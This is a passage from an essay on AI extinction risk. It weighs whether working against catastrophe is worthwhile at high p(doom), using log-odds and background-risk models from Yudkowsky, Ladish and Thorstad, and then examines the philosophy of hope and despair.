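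That same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, and he unilaterally committed Anthropic to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Altman's promise is some evidence against the premise that one company's restraint has no effect on the others, but not strong evidence, since letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" is even weaker evidence, because signing a letter requires almost no sacrifice.

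The American government is on the other side. At the end of September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. This is a serious obstacle for a company that wants binding rules on everyone, and it makes a slowdown less likely in the near future. It doesn't rule one out, however, because the obstacle depends on one elected official's continued refusal.

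Competition with China is the harder problem, because no American law binds Chinese companies. The two governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the dialogue commits neither of them to slow down. An agreement to slow down would also need a way for each side to check on the other. Without that check, each government has to act on a forecast of what the other will do. If each expects the other to race, both will race, so both forecasts will come true and neither government will find out whether the other would have stopped.

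## How much effort is worth when the chance of success is small

Working to prevent an AI catastrophe can be worthwhile even if the chance of survival is only 5%, because effort may raise that chance by more than it would raise the chance of success elsewhere. A person who rejects fatalism, and so accepts that effort changes the odds, can miss this and prefer to work on something more likely to succeed. Suppose a doctor has two patients and one dose of a drug. Karim has a 90% chance of recovery, which the drug would raise to 91%. Olga has a 5% chance, which it would raise to 15%. The doctor should give the drug to Olga, even though she will probably still die.

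The marginal value of effort is how much one more unit of work raises the chance of a good outcome, multiplied by the value of that outcome. The existing chance of success isn't part of this definition, but it can matter indirectly because it may indicate how much effort can change the odds or how much the good outcome is worth.

### Effort and the odds

A football team that is five goals down or five goals up with ten minutes left gains almost nothing by bringing on a better striker. If the scores are level, he could easily decide the match.

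A common way to model this uses log odds. The odds of survival are the chance of survival, p, divided by the chance of catastrophe, 1 − p, and the log odds, L, are the logarithm of that ratio. If a given amount of work always adds the same small amount d to the log odds, the chance of survival follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so the work raises the chance of survival by about d × p(1 − p). With d = 0.1, the increase is about 2.5 percentage points if the chance of survival is 50%, 0.9 points if it is 10%, and 0.1 points if it is 1%.

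Because p(1 − p) is the same at 10% and at 90%, an hour's work achieves as much at a p(doom) of 90% as at 10%. People who think a 10% risk is obviously worth fighting but a 90% risk is hopeless need another reason to treat them differently. At a p(doom) of 99.9%, however, the gain is only 0.01 percentage points, 250 times smaller than at even odds. Effort therefore loses most of its value when p(doom) is very close to either 0% or 100%.

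The logistic curve is an assumption, though a reasonable one for some problems. If humanity survives whenever its total effort exceeds the problem's unknown difficulty, one more unit of effort matters only if the total would otherwise have fallen just short. A forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% thinks this fairly likely, while one who puts it at 99.9% thinks humanity will almost certainly fall far short.

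For some other problems, extra effort is worth most when the risk is highest. Suppose that research groups work independently, that any one of them could find a complete solution, and that each new group has a 5% chance of doing so. A new group then removes 5% of the remaining risk.

| Chance of survival now | Gain if the work adds 0.1 to the log odds | Gain if the work removes 5% of the remaining risk |
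|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 points | 5.0 points |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 99% | 0.1 points | 0.05 points |

The last column's encouraging result for pessimists holds only if hardly anyone has tried yet. If a hundred groups are already at work and the risk is still 99%, each group's chance of success must have been about 0.01%, not 5%, and the next group will probably do no better. A pessimist's help could therefore be worth a great deal if the odds are bad because few people have worked on the problem, but it is probably worth little if they are bad because many capable people have tried and failed.

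She should also ask whether anyone could be sure enough of failure for the collapse at the bottom of the curve to matter. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) discusses physicists' arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the Earth, and warns that the models behind such arguments may be seriously flawed. An argument that survival is nearly impossible may be flawed in the same way. Suppose a forecaster's model gives humanity one chance in a million, but he thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true odds are even. His overall estimate should be about 1%, and work that adds 0.1 to the log odds raises that estimate by 0.05 percentage points, about 5,000 times the gain his model alone implies.

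### Death with dignity

In April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post called "Death With Dignity", in which he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. He recognised that people struggle to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival still leaves it at about 0%. He suggested that they aim to help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured by humanity's log odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds of survival earns one "bit" of dignity, however low the odds were to begin with.

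Yudkowsky calls it ridiculous to read the slogan as advice to accept death gracefully, because acceptance wouldn't raise the log odds of survival. He admits that, in principle, enough bits would mean nobody had to die. Each bit doubles the odds, so ten would raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 51%. But he tells readers not to get their hopes up, because he expects further bad news to outweigh the gains.

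Log odds are a sensible way to rank projects, since whatever raises them also raises the probability, but they are a bad way to decide how much to sacrifice. Doubling the odds of survival always earns one bit of dignity, but it adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival when that chance is 0.1%, and about 17 when it is 33%. Yudkowsky seems to decide how hard to work by the probability. He writes that he fought hardest when survival looked closer to 50%, burned himself out to some degree, and is now trying a little less hard. If every bit of dignity were worth the same, he would have had no reason to work hardest then.

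According to *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, Yudkowsky is proposing that people swap one goal for another. Someone who wants humanity to survive, but thinks nothing she can do gives it a decent chance, may end up doing nothing. She could try to change her psychology, which is difficult. She could persuade herself that some plan is likely to work, but a false belief about one thing tends to spread to others. Or she could replace the all-or-nothing goal of survival with raising the log odds of survival, which she can do a little at a time. The post regards changing the goal as the safer trick. A commenter compares it to soldiers in a hopeless battle who resolve to fight to the last breath instead of telling themselves that a miracle will save them.

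But pursuing a substitute goal can lead to different actions from pursuing the original. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, and a risky project is equally likely to quadruple the odds or to quarter them. The average change in log odds is zero, so somebody trying to increase the log odds would be indifferent to the project. Yet it raises the overall chance of survival to about 0.21%, so somebody who wanted humanity to survive would go ahead. Yudkowsky could correctly reply that the log odds also rise if they are calculated from that overall chance. But the new goal is then safe only if people keep checking it against the original.

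He is more convincing about wishful planning. A researcher may argue that if a scheme can't work, everyone is dead anyway, so he should act as though it will. It is rational to concentrate on the situations in which one's choice matters, but this argument wrongly assumes that the scheme does no harm if it can't work. Suppose the scheme has a 5% chance of being feasible, in which case it would add 10 percentage points to the chance of survival. The expected gain is half a point. If it isn't feasible, it uses up money and trust that other people needed, and lowers the chance of survival by one point. The expected loss is then 0.95 points, nearly twice the expected gain.

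Yudkowsky also doubts that people stop at one convenient assumption. He thinks that whenever they meet another unpleasant possibility, they reason that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. After five such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a probability of about 0.03%. He would allow one such assumption at most. He also objects to lying about the odds, because if honest people start telling comforting lies, nobody will be able to rely on what they say when a real opportunity comes.

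Some of his pessimism about plans seems excessive. He claims that in a field this untested, a plan that seems 40% likely to work has almost no chance. But the first test of an atomic bomb worked, although its designers could test many of the parts separately. He also says that when an engineer has misunderstood something fundamental, the surprise usually makes the task harder. This is probably true, but when the chance of survival is already 0.1%, bad surprises can lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points, while a good one could raise it by far more. Unless his estimate already accounts for good surprises, it is too low.

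### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the aim of raising the log odds but disliked the slogan, which made him think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. He took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one particular card, called an "out", from the thirty left in her deck. Losing by a smaller margin would gain her nothing, so she should arrange her position so that she wins if the card comes, which gives her about a 3% chance.

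Ladish says his strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differs. He finds his version more motivating and expects others will too, though he isn't sure how many. Like Yudkowsky, he warns against betting everything on one unlikely scheme. He advises anyone who can't see an out to look for one, for instance by searching for new alignment methods, recruiting talented researchers or finding policies that would allow more time.

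Commenters on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected that a card player knows what is in her deck, while nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. This is a serious problem for the metaphor, because if one of the outs is that things are less bad than they look, a desperate gamble may lose a game that ordinary good play would have won. One commenter added that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few readers who decided they had to do something drastic could do more harm than many encouraged readers would do good.

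Ladish thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to make good plans at all. He mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure. He also replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The example is not very reassuring, since the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground.

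Although they disagreed about the slogan, both men have since spent much of their time trying to persuade outsiders. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that even if the most careful companies backed off, another company would destroy the world about a year later. In their 2025 book, he and Soares call for an international halt, which would bind that other company too. Ladish went on to lead Palisade Research, a group that demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour to the public and to policymakers.

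### When there are several threats

The arithmetic so far assumes that preventing one catastrophe is enough. If humanity faces several independent threats, it has to survive each of them, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one.

Take a pandemic threat with a 50% chance of killing everyone and an AI threat with the same chance. Humanity survives both with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and removing the pandemic threat raises this to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points. If the AI threat is 95% instead, humanity starts with 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%, and removing the pandemic threat raises this to only 5%. The same achievement is worth a tenth as much, because the people it saves will probably die of something else. (People who reason this way about their own health show what researchers call rational fatalism.)

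This is a sound argument that a bleak outlook can lower the value of effort, but it applies to work on the smaller threat. Removing the 95% threat would raise survival from 2.5% to 50%. So if people who work on pandemics care only about human survival, a high p(doom) from AI should discourage them more than it should discourage people who work on AI.

David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows how much background risk can matter. He starts from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the benefit of spending $250 billion on biosecurity, if that cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that without a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth at any time for a million years. Under one of their three estimates of biological risk, each year of life saved would cost between $18 and $50.

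Thorstad then adds the risk of extinction from everything else. If b is the biological risk per century and r is the total risk per century, the programme saves roughly 10¹² × 0.01b/r² years of life, so if the total risk doubles and b stays the same, the benefit falls to a quarter. With a total risk of 1% per century, the cost per year of life saved is still 18 to 50 dollars. At 20% it rises to 7,100 to 20,000 dollars, compared with about 100 dollars for the best global health charities. If the programme lowers biological risk only in the present century, which Thorstad finds more realistic, the cost at 20% is 35,000 to 100,000 dollars.

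People who work on AI can't ignore this argument entirely, because the risk from AI may itself consist of several threats. Perfectly obedient AI systems wouldn't take over, but somebody could still order them to make a plague. Ladish expects any successful plan to need several things to go right. If so, a technical breakthrough may help little unless other people also succeed at politics and security.

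On the other hand, a single measure may reduce several threats. If a slowdown in AI development halved both the 95% threat and the 50% threat, humanity's chance of survival would rise from 2.5% to about 39% (0.525 × 0.75). Facing many serious threats is therefore a reason to look for measures that reduce more than one of them.

### When every century is dangerous

If the danger returns every century, preventing a catastrophe in this one may only keep humanity safe until the next. Thorstad formalized this argument in *High risk, low reward* and concluded that the higher we think the risk is, the weaker the case for reducing it may become.

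His simplest model takes each century of human life to be worth v, gives each century the same risk r of extinction, and assumes that nothing valuable happens afterwards. Humanity survives the present century with probability 1 − r, the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

When r is 20%, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. When r is 0.1%, it comes to 999.

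Now somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later risks. This raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving it is worth v plus everything expected afterwards, which is v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. So the value of the work is

fr × v/r = fv.

Reducing the risk for a century by a given proportion is worth the same however high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and even eliminating it is worth only one extra century. If the work instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth of a century when the risk is 20%.

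This also breaks the symmetry of the logistic curve. Adding d to the log odds of surviving this century raises the chance of survival by about d × r(1 − r), and survival is worth v/r, so the effort is worth d(1 − r)v. With d = 0.1, that is 0.09v when the risk is 10% per century and 0.01v when it is 90%. The same shift in log odds is therefore worth nine times as much to the optimist as to the pessimist, because the optimist expects the future she is protecting to last longer.

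Assuming that later centuries will be better doesn't help much when the risk is high. If their value grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half the value of the present century at a risk of 20% per century, and 50 times its value at 0.2%. Thorstad also considers work that cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century. At a risk of 20%, this is worth five-ninths of a century's value in the simple model.

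Preventing extinction is still valuable, because a century of civilisation is worth a great deal. Thorstad disputes the claim that prevention has astronomical value, far beyond that of fighting poverty or disease. He argues that preventing a catastrophe is worth more if later catastrophes are unlikely. The headline of Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) could be misread as saying that cheerful people are better at preventing catastrophes.

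The obvious reply is that the risk may not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. If humanity gets through, it may be safe for a very long time. Thorstad models this with a risk of r for N centuries, followed by a much lower risk s. A safe future is then worth v(1 − s)/s, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

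fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first part can't exceed the value of one century. Almost all the value comes from the second part, which is the increase in the chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
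|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. If surviving would give them a long and happy life, the first person should put a lot of effort into surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die before the year ends, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

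He accepts that a short time of perils followed by lasting safety would restore the case for astronomical value, but he doubts we have good reason to expect one. People who think the risk is high now usually blame new technology, and there will be more new technology later. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague. An economic argument holds that richer societies will spend more on safety, but the model behind it treats consumption as the source of danger, while AI and engineered diseases become dangerous through advances in technology. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but he doubts a few settlers on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth.

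In a footnote, he sets aside the argument that matters most here, that AI itself could end the time of perils. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes this argument against him. It treats advanced AI as a transitional danger that humanity faces once, whereas nuclear war could happen in any year. If people survive the arrival of superintelligence, that risk may not persist, and a benevolent system might protect them from other risks too. The post gives a 5 or 10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was just a subjective judgement.

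Even a 5% chance that the danger is confined to this century would make reducing it worth far more. If the risk afterwards is 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth about 200 centuries. A 5% chance of this is worth 10 centuries, a hundred times the 0.1 that the simple model gives. But if wars or new inventions pushed the average risk afterwards back up to 1% per century, the 200 centuries would shrink to 2, and a 5% chance of them would be worth 0.1, the same as in the simple model.

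So Thorstad's argument is weaker against people like Yudkowsky, who see superintelligence as a single test that humanity will pass or fail, than against people who see AI as the latest in an endless series of dangerous technologies. Thorstad later concludes, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), that correcting the usual errors puts the value of prevention far below leading estimates, "potentially low enough" to threaten the case for prevention.

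### Very small chances of making a difference

Trying to prevent the deaths of everyone alive can be justified without assuming a million-year future. Thorstad grants that some work may be worth doing for the sake of present people alone, and that his models do little to challenge this. *Probing the Improbable* also counts harm to present people, treating a probability p of destroying the Earth as at least as bad as 6.5 billion × p certain deaths, based on the world's population when the paper appeared.

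The same method gives a rough answer for the dental nurse in Leeds, whose lifetime of campaigning would lower the risk of losing control of AI by about three in a hundred million. Ruth thinks half of such disasters would kill everyone. With eight billion people alive, the nurse would prevent 0.00000003 × 0.5 × 8 billion = 120 deaths on average. Thorstad quotes a figure of about 5,000 dollars per life saved by malaria nets, so she could do as much good by donating 600,000 dollars for nets, or 15,000 a year for forty years. She probably can't afford that. But if her influence is a hundred times smaller than assumed, her campaigning would save about one life on average, and she could match it with a single donation of 6,000 dollars.

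Averages may also seem the wrong thing to care about for someone who will almost certainly save nobody. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweigh ordinary goods that are certain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, calculated that if 10¹⁶ people might live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives. If this reasoning is right, almost any project with the faintest chance of preventing extinction should take priority over feeding the hungry, which many people take as a sign that the method is flawed.

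Ignoring probabilities below some threshold would avoid fanaticism, but it would also rule out sensible precautions. The chance that a seat belt will save your life on a short drive is far below one in a million, and it would still be silly to leave it off. A threshold also fails for groups, such as the political party whose members each have one vote. A million campaigners like the nurse would together lower the risk by about 3 percentage points, if their effects added up, but none of them would campaign if they each applied a threshold.

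The objection is strongest against someone who can justify a project only by multiplying a tiny probability by trillions of possible descendants. It is much weaker against a project that would be worthwhile for people alive now, and weaker still against a government that could lower the risk by several percentage points. A high p(doom) doesn't determine which case someone is in, because the objection depends on how likely her own work is to prevent a catastrophe.

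Some reasons to act don't depend on the chance of success. An engineer who finds a dangerous fault in a bridge ought to report it even if she expects her manager to ignore her, because reporting it is part of her job. A person who agrees that everyone should contribute to a common defence has a reason to do her share, because it would be unfair not to, even if her contribution won't affect whether the defence holds. And a programmer who thinks a system may kill people has a reason not to help build it, even if someone else would do the work in his place.

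This kind of morality doesn't always favour working on AI. As Thorstad notes, people may have a right to give special weight to their own lives, and other duties, such as making amends for past injustice, may come first. After writing to her MP and giving some money, the nurse could reasonably decide she has done her share and spend the weekend with her children. The programmer can't do the same, because his duty is to stop doing something, and no number of letters or donations would make up for carrying on.

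## Despair and hope: what they are and when the facts justify them

Two people can agree about p(doom) and how much their work would achieve, and still differ about whether to hope. One goes on imagining a good future and planning for it. The other wants that future just as much but has given up on it. They accept the same facts, so it isn't obvious that either is mistaken.

### What separates hope from despair

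On the standard philosophical account, someone hopes for an outcome if she wants it and thinks it is possible but not certain. The account sets no minimum probability, so people can hope for a miracle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) describes the main objection, that two people can have the same desire and the same belief about the odds while one hopes and the other despairs.

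*Despair*, by Milona and Stockdale, discusses an example from the philosopher Adrienne Martin. Bess and Alan have terminal cancer and have joined a trial of an experimental drug that has about a 1% chance of curing them. Bess calls the 1% her lifeline. Alan despairs of a cure and takes part to help future patients. The standard account counts both of them as hoping, so it must be incomplete.

Luc Bovens thinks it leaves out mental imaging, the time a hopeful person spends imagining what she hopes for. This implies that Alan despairs because he doesn't picture himself cured. But people in despair often picture what they want in painful detail. A father who thinks AI will kill everyone in the 2030s may vividly imagine his daughter's wedding and feel worse for it. Andrew Chignell's version avoids this problem. He thinks Bess tends to focus on the cure as possible, and Alan on the cure as unlikely.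 This might explain how a month of reading bad news could turn someone's hope into despair without changing her p(doom). But an engineer may dwell on how unlikely a plan is to work without despairing, because she is trying to improve it.

Ariel Meirav argues that hope and despair depend on how a person sees the things outside their control that decide the outcome, such as nature, God or other people. Someone who hopes sees them as good, and someone who despairs sees them as not good. This fits AI fairly well, since nearly everyone depends on what a few companies and governments do. On this view, if two voters both put the chance of a treaty at 20%, the one who trusts governments will hope and the one who doesn't will despair. But dissidents hope for change under governments they consider thoroughly bad, and a lottery player can hope to win without believing that the machine favours her. Milona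 and Stockdale add the case of a man with an addiction who despairs, despite a supportive family and excellent treatment, because he has given up on himself.

In Martin's own account, Bess treats the 1% chance as high enough to justify thinking about a cure and planning for it, and treats her wish to live as a reason to do so. Alan agrees about the probability but thinks it is too low to justify any of this. This account is probably the most useful one for AI, because it explains how a researcher can act on a 5% chance of survival without pretending that it is 50%. It does make hope sound rather deliberate, though, and people also have hopes they think they shouldn't have, such as the hope that a friend they envy will suffer.

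Milona and Stockdale treat despair as a kind of sadness. A person in despair believes or feels that what she wants won't happen, and feels that her reasons for taking that outcome seriously have been decisively defeated. She sees no point in trying, although she may know that success is possible. The feeling can contradict her beliefs. After a breakup, a man may despair of ever being happy again while believing, from what he knows of other people, that he probably will be. The young programmer who put his p(doom) at 15% and stopped planning ahead is in the same position, because by his own estimate catastrophe is unlikely. On this account, a person can also feel hope and despair together, as when someone says that she has given up on finding love but part of her can't help hoping.

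### Grief, fear, resignation and depression

Someone who says she despairs about AI may be afraid rather than despairing. Fear is a response to danger, and it usually makes people want to escape. A man running out of a burning building is frightened, but he hasn't given up on getting out. Even a 10% risk of everyone's death is enough to justify fear.

Grief is a response to a loss that has already happened. It can include pleasant memories of the dead, and it needn't involve giving up on any goal. A resigned person has stopped struggling and, unlike a person in despair, usually no longer wants the outcome badly enough for its loss to hurt much.

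Depression is harder to separate from despair. Social scientists who study "deaths of despair" (deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol) have counted hopeless thoughts, irritability, recklessness and disturbed sleep as forms of despair. Milona and Stockdale reply that all of these can occur without despair, as when pregnancy disturbs sleep. Despair is usually about something in particular, whereas depression can make every prospect look bad, including ones that have nothing to do with AI. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, by a parent who expects AI to kill everyone, suggests that predicting doom can make people depressed and that depressed people find doom easier to believe. An argument about p(doom) probably won't do much for someone who was depressed before they began to expect doom.

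### The argument for despair

The case for despairing about AI has three premises:

1. An AI catastrophe is probable.
2. Despair fits the probable loss of what we value most.
3. We ought to have the attitudes that fit our situation.
4. So we ought to despair.

Premise 1 is false on most researchers' estimates and true on Soares's, but "probable" may be too weak for the argument. *The Value of Climate Despair* (Menges and Altehenger 2025) defends despair about climate change and describes it as involving the thought that a terrible event is very likely or certain. Someone with a p(doom) of 55% who has that thought is mistaken, because on her own forecast humanity has a 45% chance of avoiding doom. The argument therefore needs a p(doom) of perhaps 90% or 95%, which few forecasters would accept.

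Suppose one of them is right and the risk is 95%. Whether despair fits then depends on what despair represents. Menges and Altehenger think it represents an enormous and very likely loss, and if they are right, it fits. But despair usually also includes the thought that there is no point in trying, and a high p(doom) doesn't show that, since effort can still be worth a lot when success is unlikely. McKinnon argues similarly in *Climate Change* (2014) that people who despair because they think cutting their own emissions makes no difference are relying on an unsound judgement.

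How much a person would have to risk or give up also matters. A 1% chance of saving your house from a fire justifies making a phone call but not running back into the flames. For most people, the things that might help with AI, such as writing to a representative, are more like the phone call. A nurse who could help only by abandoning her family and moving to Washington might reasonably think that her reasons for doing so are outweighed. She could despair of making much difference herself without despairing of humanity, because other people may still prevent a catastrophe.

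So premise 2 is plausible if despair is only intense sorrow about what will probably happen, but much less plausible if it includes giving up. Giving up is what makes the conclusion alarming.

Premise 3 is too strong, because an emotion can be fitting without being required. Menges and Altehenger say explicitly that they don't claim anyone ought to feel climate despair. Sadness would be a fitting response to the death of every stranger who dies today, but there are about 170,000 of them, and nobody has a duty to be sad about each one. Other emotions may also be fitting at the same time. A woman who is sure that the world is ending may have a new baby, and delight at the baby is fitting.

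We can still draw the weaker conclusion that a person makes no mistake in despairing if catastrophe is very likely and nothing she could do about it is worth the sacrifice.

### An attitude can fit without being useful

An emotion fits when it represents its object correctly, and it is useful when having it does some good. A climber on a narrow ledge is in danger, so his fear fits, but it isn't useful because it makes his hands shake. If someone offered him a thousand pounds to be afraid of a harmless kitten, that fear would be useful but wouldn't fit.

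Most public criticism of despair is about its usefulness. In *On the Coming Inevitable End of the World*, a psychotherapist calls talk of inevitable collapse "suicidal thinking" and says that people who see no future stop planning and choose short-term gratification. This is a serious reason for therapists and journalists to be careful about what they tell the public, but it isn't evidence that the collapse won't come.

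The psychotherapist also makes an argument that does bear on accuracy. For years people have predicted that the millennium bug, peak oil, bird flu and much else would end civilisation, and it is still here. This record justifies some distrust of anyone who predicts the end, but it is weak evidence about machines more capable than people, which don't exist yet.

Whether despair is useful can affect whether the facts justify it, because despair, like a forecast, can be self-fulfilling. If everyone working on AI safety gave up, the facts would justify their despair more, but partly because they had given up. This is a good reason for a movement to resist despair, but hardly one for a person with no influence over AI.

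Nguyen, in *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown*, doubts that usefulness should always take priority over whether despair fits the facts. Nguyen draws on Amia Srinivasan's work on anger. Srinivasan imagines someone who knows about injustice and carries out all her moral duties but feels nothing about it, and thinks this person lacks something. If that is right, people who suppress a fitting despair for the good of their cause lose something valuable. Nguyen also thinks it is unfair to ask them to suppress it. A climate scientist may have to hide her despair so that politicians don't dismiss her as hysterical, even though she didn't cause the problem. Srinivasan calls this kind of burden "affective injustice".

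Setting aside a fitting emotion is a burden, but plenty of difficult work requires it without any obvious injustice. A surgeon may have to put aside her sadness for a few hours to operate on a dying child, and hardly anybody would want her to do otherwise. Her sadness is still fitting, and she can cry afterwards. Nguyen concedes that climate change may be urgent enough for an emotion's usefulness to take priority over its fittingness, and that seems even more likely when everyone's life is at stake.

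### Despair as honesty and respect

The best defences of despair concern climate change, where some of the losses have already happened. In October 2024, floods in the Valencia region killed more than 200 people. Menges and Altehenger imagine someone who loses her family and home in a flood and wakes the next morning with new desires that suit her circumstances. They think there would be something cold and even frightening about her. Despair shows what a person cares about, and it can remind distracted people how bad things are.

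They also suggest that despair can give people a pause in which to rethink their plans. They admit that this is armchair thinking, extrapolated from research showing that sadness tends to make people deliberate longer and rely less on stereotypes. They answer the charge that despair leads to inaction by citing the sociologist Deborah Gould, who argues that widespread despair preceded and accompanied the direct-action AIDS activism of the 1980s in America.

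These points carry over to AI only in part. A resident of a low-lying Pacific island who expects to lose her home has strong scientific evidence for that, while the evidence for an AI catastrophe is much more disputed. AI has also caused no extinctions, so despair over past extinctions has no counterpart here, though an illustrator who has lost her trade to image generators might despair over that loss. Despairing about AI shows that a person cares about humanity, but so would fear or anger.

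Nguyen has a different reason for thinking that climate despair is fitting. Even if each person's actions make a difference, the problem undermines people's ability to act well. The emissions from a flight between Edinburgh and Berlin may harm someone on the other side of the world a century later, and hardly anyone can weigh eating a slice of cheese against possible deaths from heat. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 young people in ten countries, about 44% said that climate change made them feel despair, and Nguyen thinks they have noticed something true about their situation. Perhaps they have, but people can still influence the problem, even if it is hard, and frustration seems more fitting than despair. The causes of AI risk are also much more concentrated than those of climate change. An ordinary person may feel just as powerless about AI, but she can identify those who do have power over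 it, because a few companies train the most capable systems and a handful of governments could stop them.

Some writers think of despair as a feature of a whole period. The philosopher Torres's (2026) essay on AI doomerism, *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, is named after a political scientist's reply when Torres asked how he was in about 2017. Torres uses the term "existential mood" for a public mood that arises from what people take for granted about whether human extinction is possible, how likely it is, whether it could come soon, and whether it is inevitable in the long run.

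For most of Western history, according to Torres, nearly everyone thought that humanity couldn't be destroyed. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes expected people to disappear from the Earth and later return. Christians believed in immortal souls, so permanent extinction made no sense to them. In the nineteenth century Christianity began to lose influence. Physicists also discovered the second law of thermodynamics and concluded from it that the Earth would one day be uninhabitable. In 1903 Bertrand Russell lamented that everything humanity had achieved would be buried in the ruins of the universe.

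The Victorians' gloom was partly a response to a discovery, so defenders of despair can cite it against anyone who treats a gloomy mood as a sort of illness. But people can pick up a mood, and the assumptions behind it, from their friends without examining a single forecast. A widespread feeling of doom is therefore weak evidence that doom is coming. Russell's example also shows that certainty of a catastrophe isn't enough for despair. Most people who know that the Earth will eventually become uninhabitable don't despair over it, presumably because it is so far away, so despair about AI requires a catastrophe that is near as well as likely. The political scientist's remark assumes even more, because a funeral implies that the death has already happened.

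### Reasons to hope, and reasons to distrust hope

Immanuel Kant thought that people have a duty to work for a morally better and more peaceful world. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so anyone who accepts this duty has to regard success as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Kant, the evidence permits hope as long as nobody has proved the goal impossible. By that standard, people could still hope at a p(doom) of 99%.

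But the argument establishes only that we must think success possible, and Alan thinks his cure possible too. To justify hope, Kant also needs the psychological claim that people lose heart without it. He eventually rejected the idea that moral motivation depends on hoping for happiness in proportion to one's virtue, but he still held that without hope for better times nobody would have come to care about the common good. This is surely true of some people, but others carry on out of duty or stubbornness. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* guesses that the chance of success is 3 or 5% and refuses to find hope in the fact that "there's a chance", but still favors trying, because a good person wouldn't retire to the countryside. Yet someone who plans around a 5% chance, in case luck makes the work useful, has much the same attitude as Bess, whatever they call it.

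According to Dout and Obst, despair can also make action seem too demanding. They defend a duty to act in hope of a more just climate future, which they think weighs differently on advantaged and disadvantaged people. A duty to act in hope is more reasonable than a duty to feel hopeful, because people can't stop despairing by deciding to.

Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) describes a hope that can survive the loss of everything specific a person hoped for. Lear writes about the Crow, a Native American people whose way of life ended when the buffalo disappeared and they moved onto a reservation. Someone with radical hope trusts that something good will emerge, though she can't yet say what. If people lost control of AI but stayed alive, they might need this kind of hope. It gives no comfort about extinction, because nobody would be left for anything good to happen to. Radical hope is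 also a poor guide to choosing between plans, because it doesn't specify what would count as success.

Hope has had many critics. The Stoic philosopher Seneca compared hope and fear to a prisoner and the guard handcuffed to him, and advised people to give up both and focus on the present. Arthur Schopenhauer complained that hope makes what we wish for seem probable. According to Nguyen, Jakob Huber thinks hope can go wrong through wishful thinking, complacency, and fixation on one goal. With AI, a researcher may overrate her method because she badly wants it to work. An official may do nothing because he hopes the companies will solve the problem. A campaigner may hold out for a permanent worldwide ban and ignore a smaller measure that governments would accept. Huber thinks a short episode of despair can correct such mistakes, provided hope returns afterwards.

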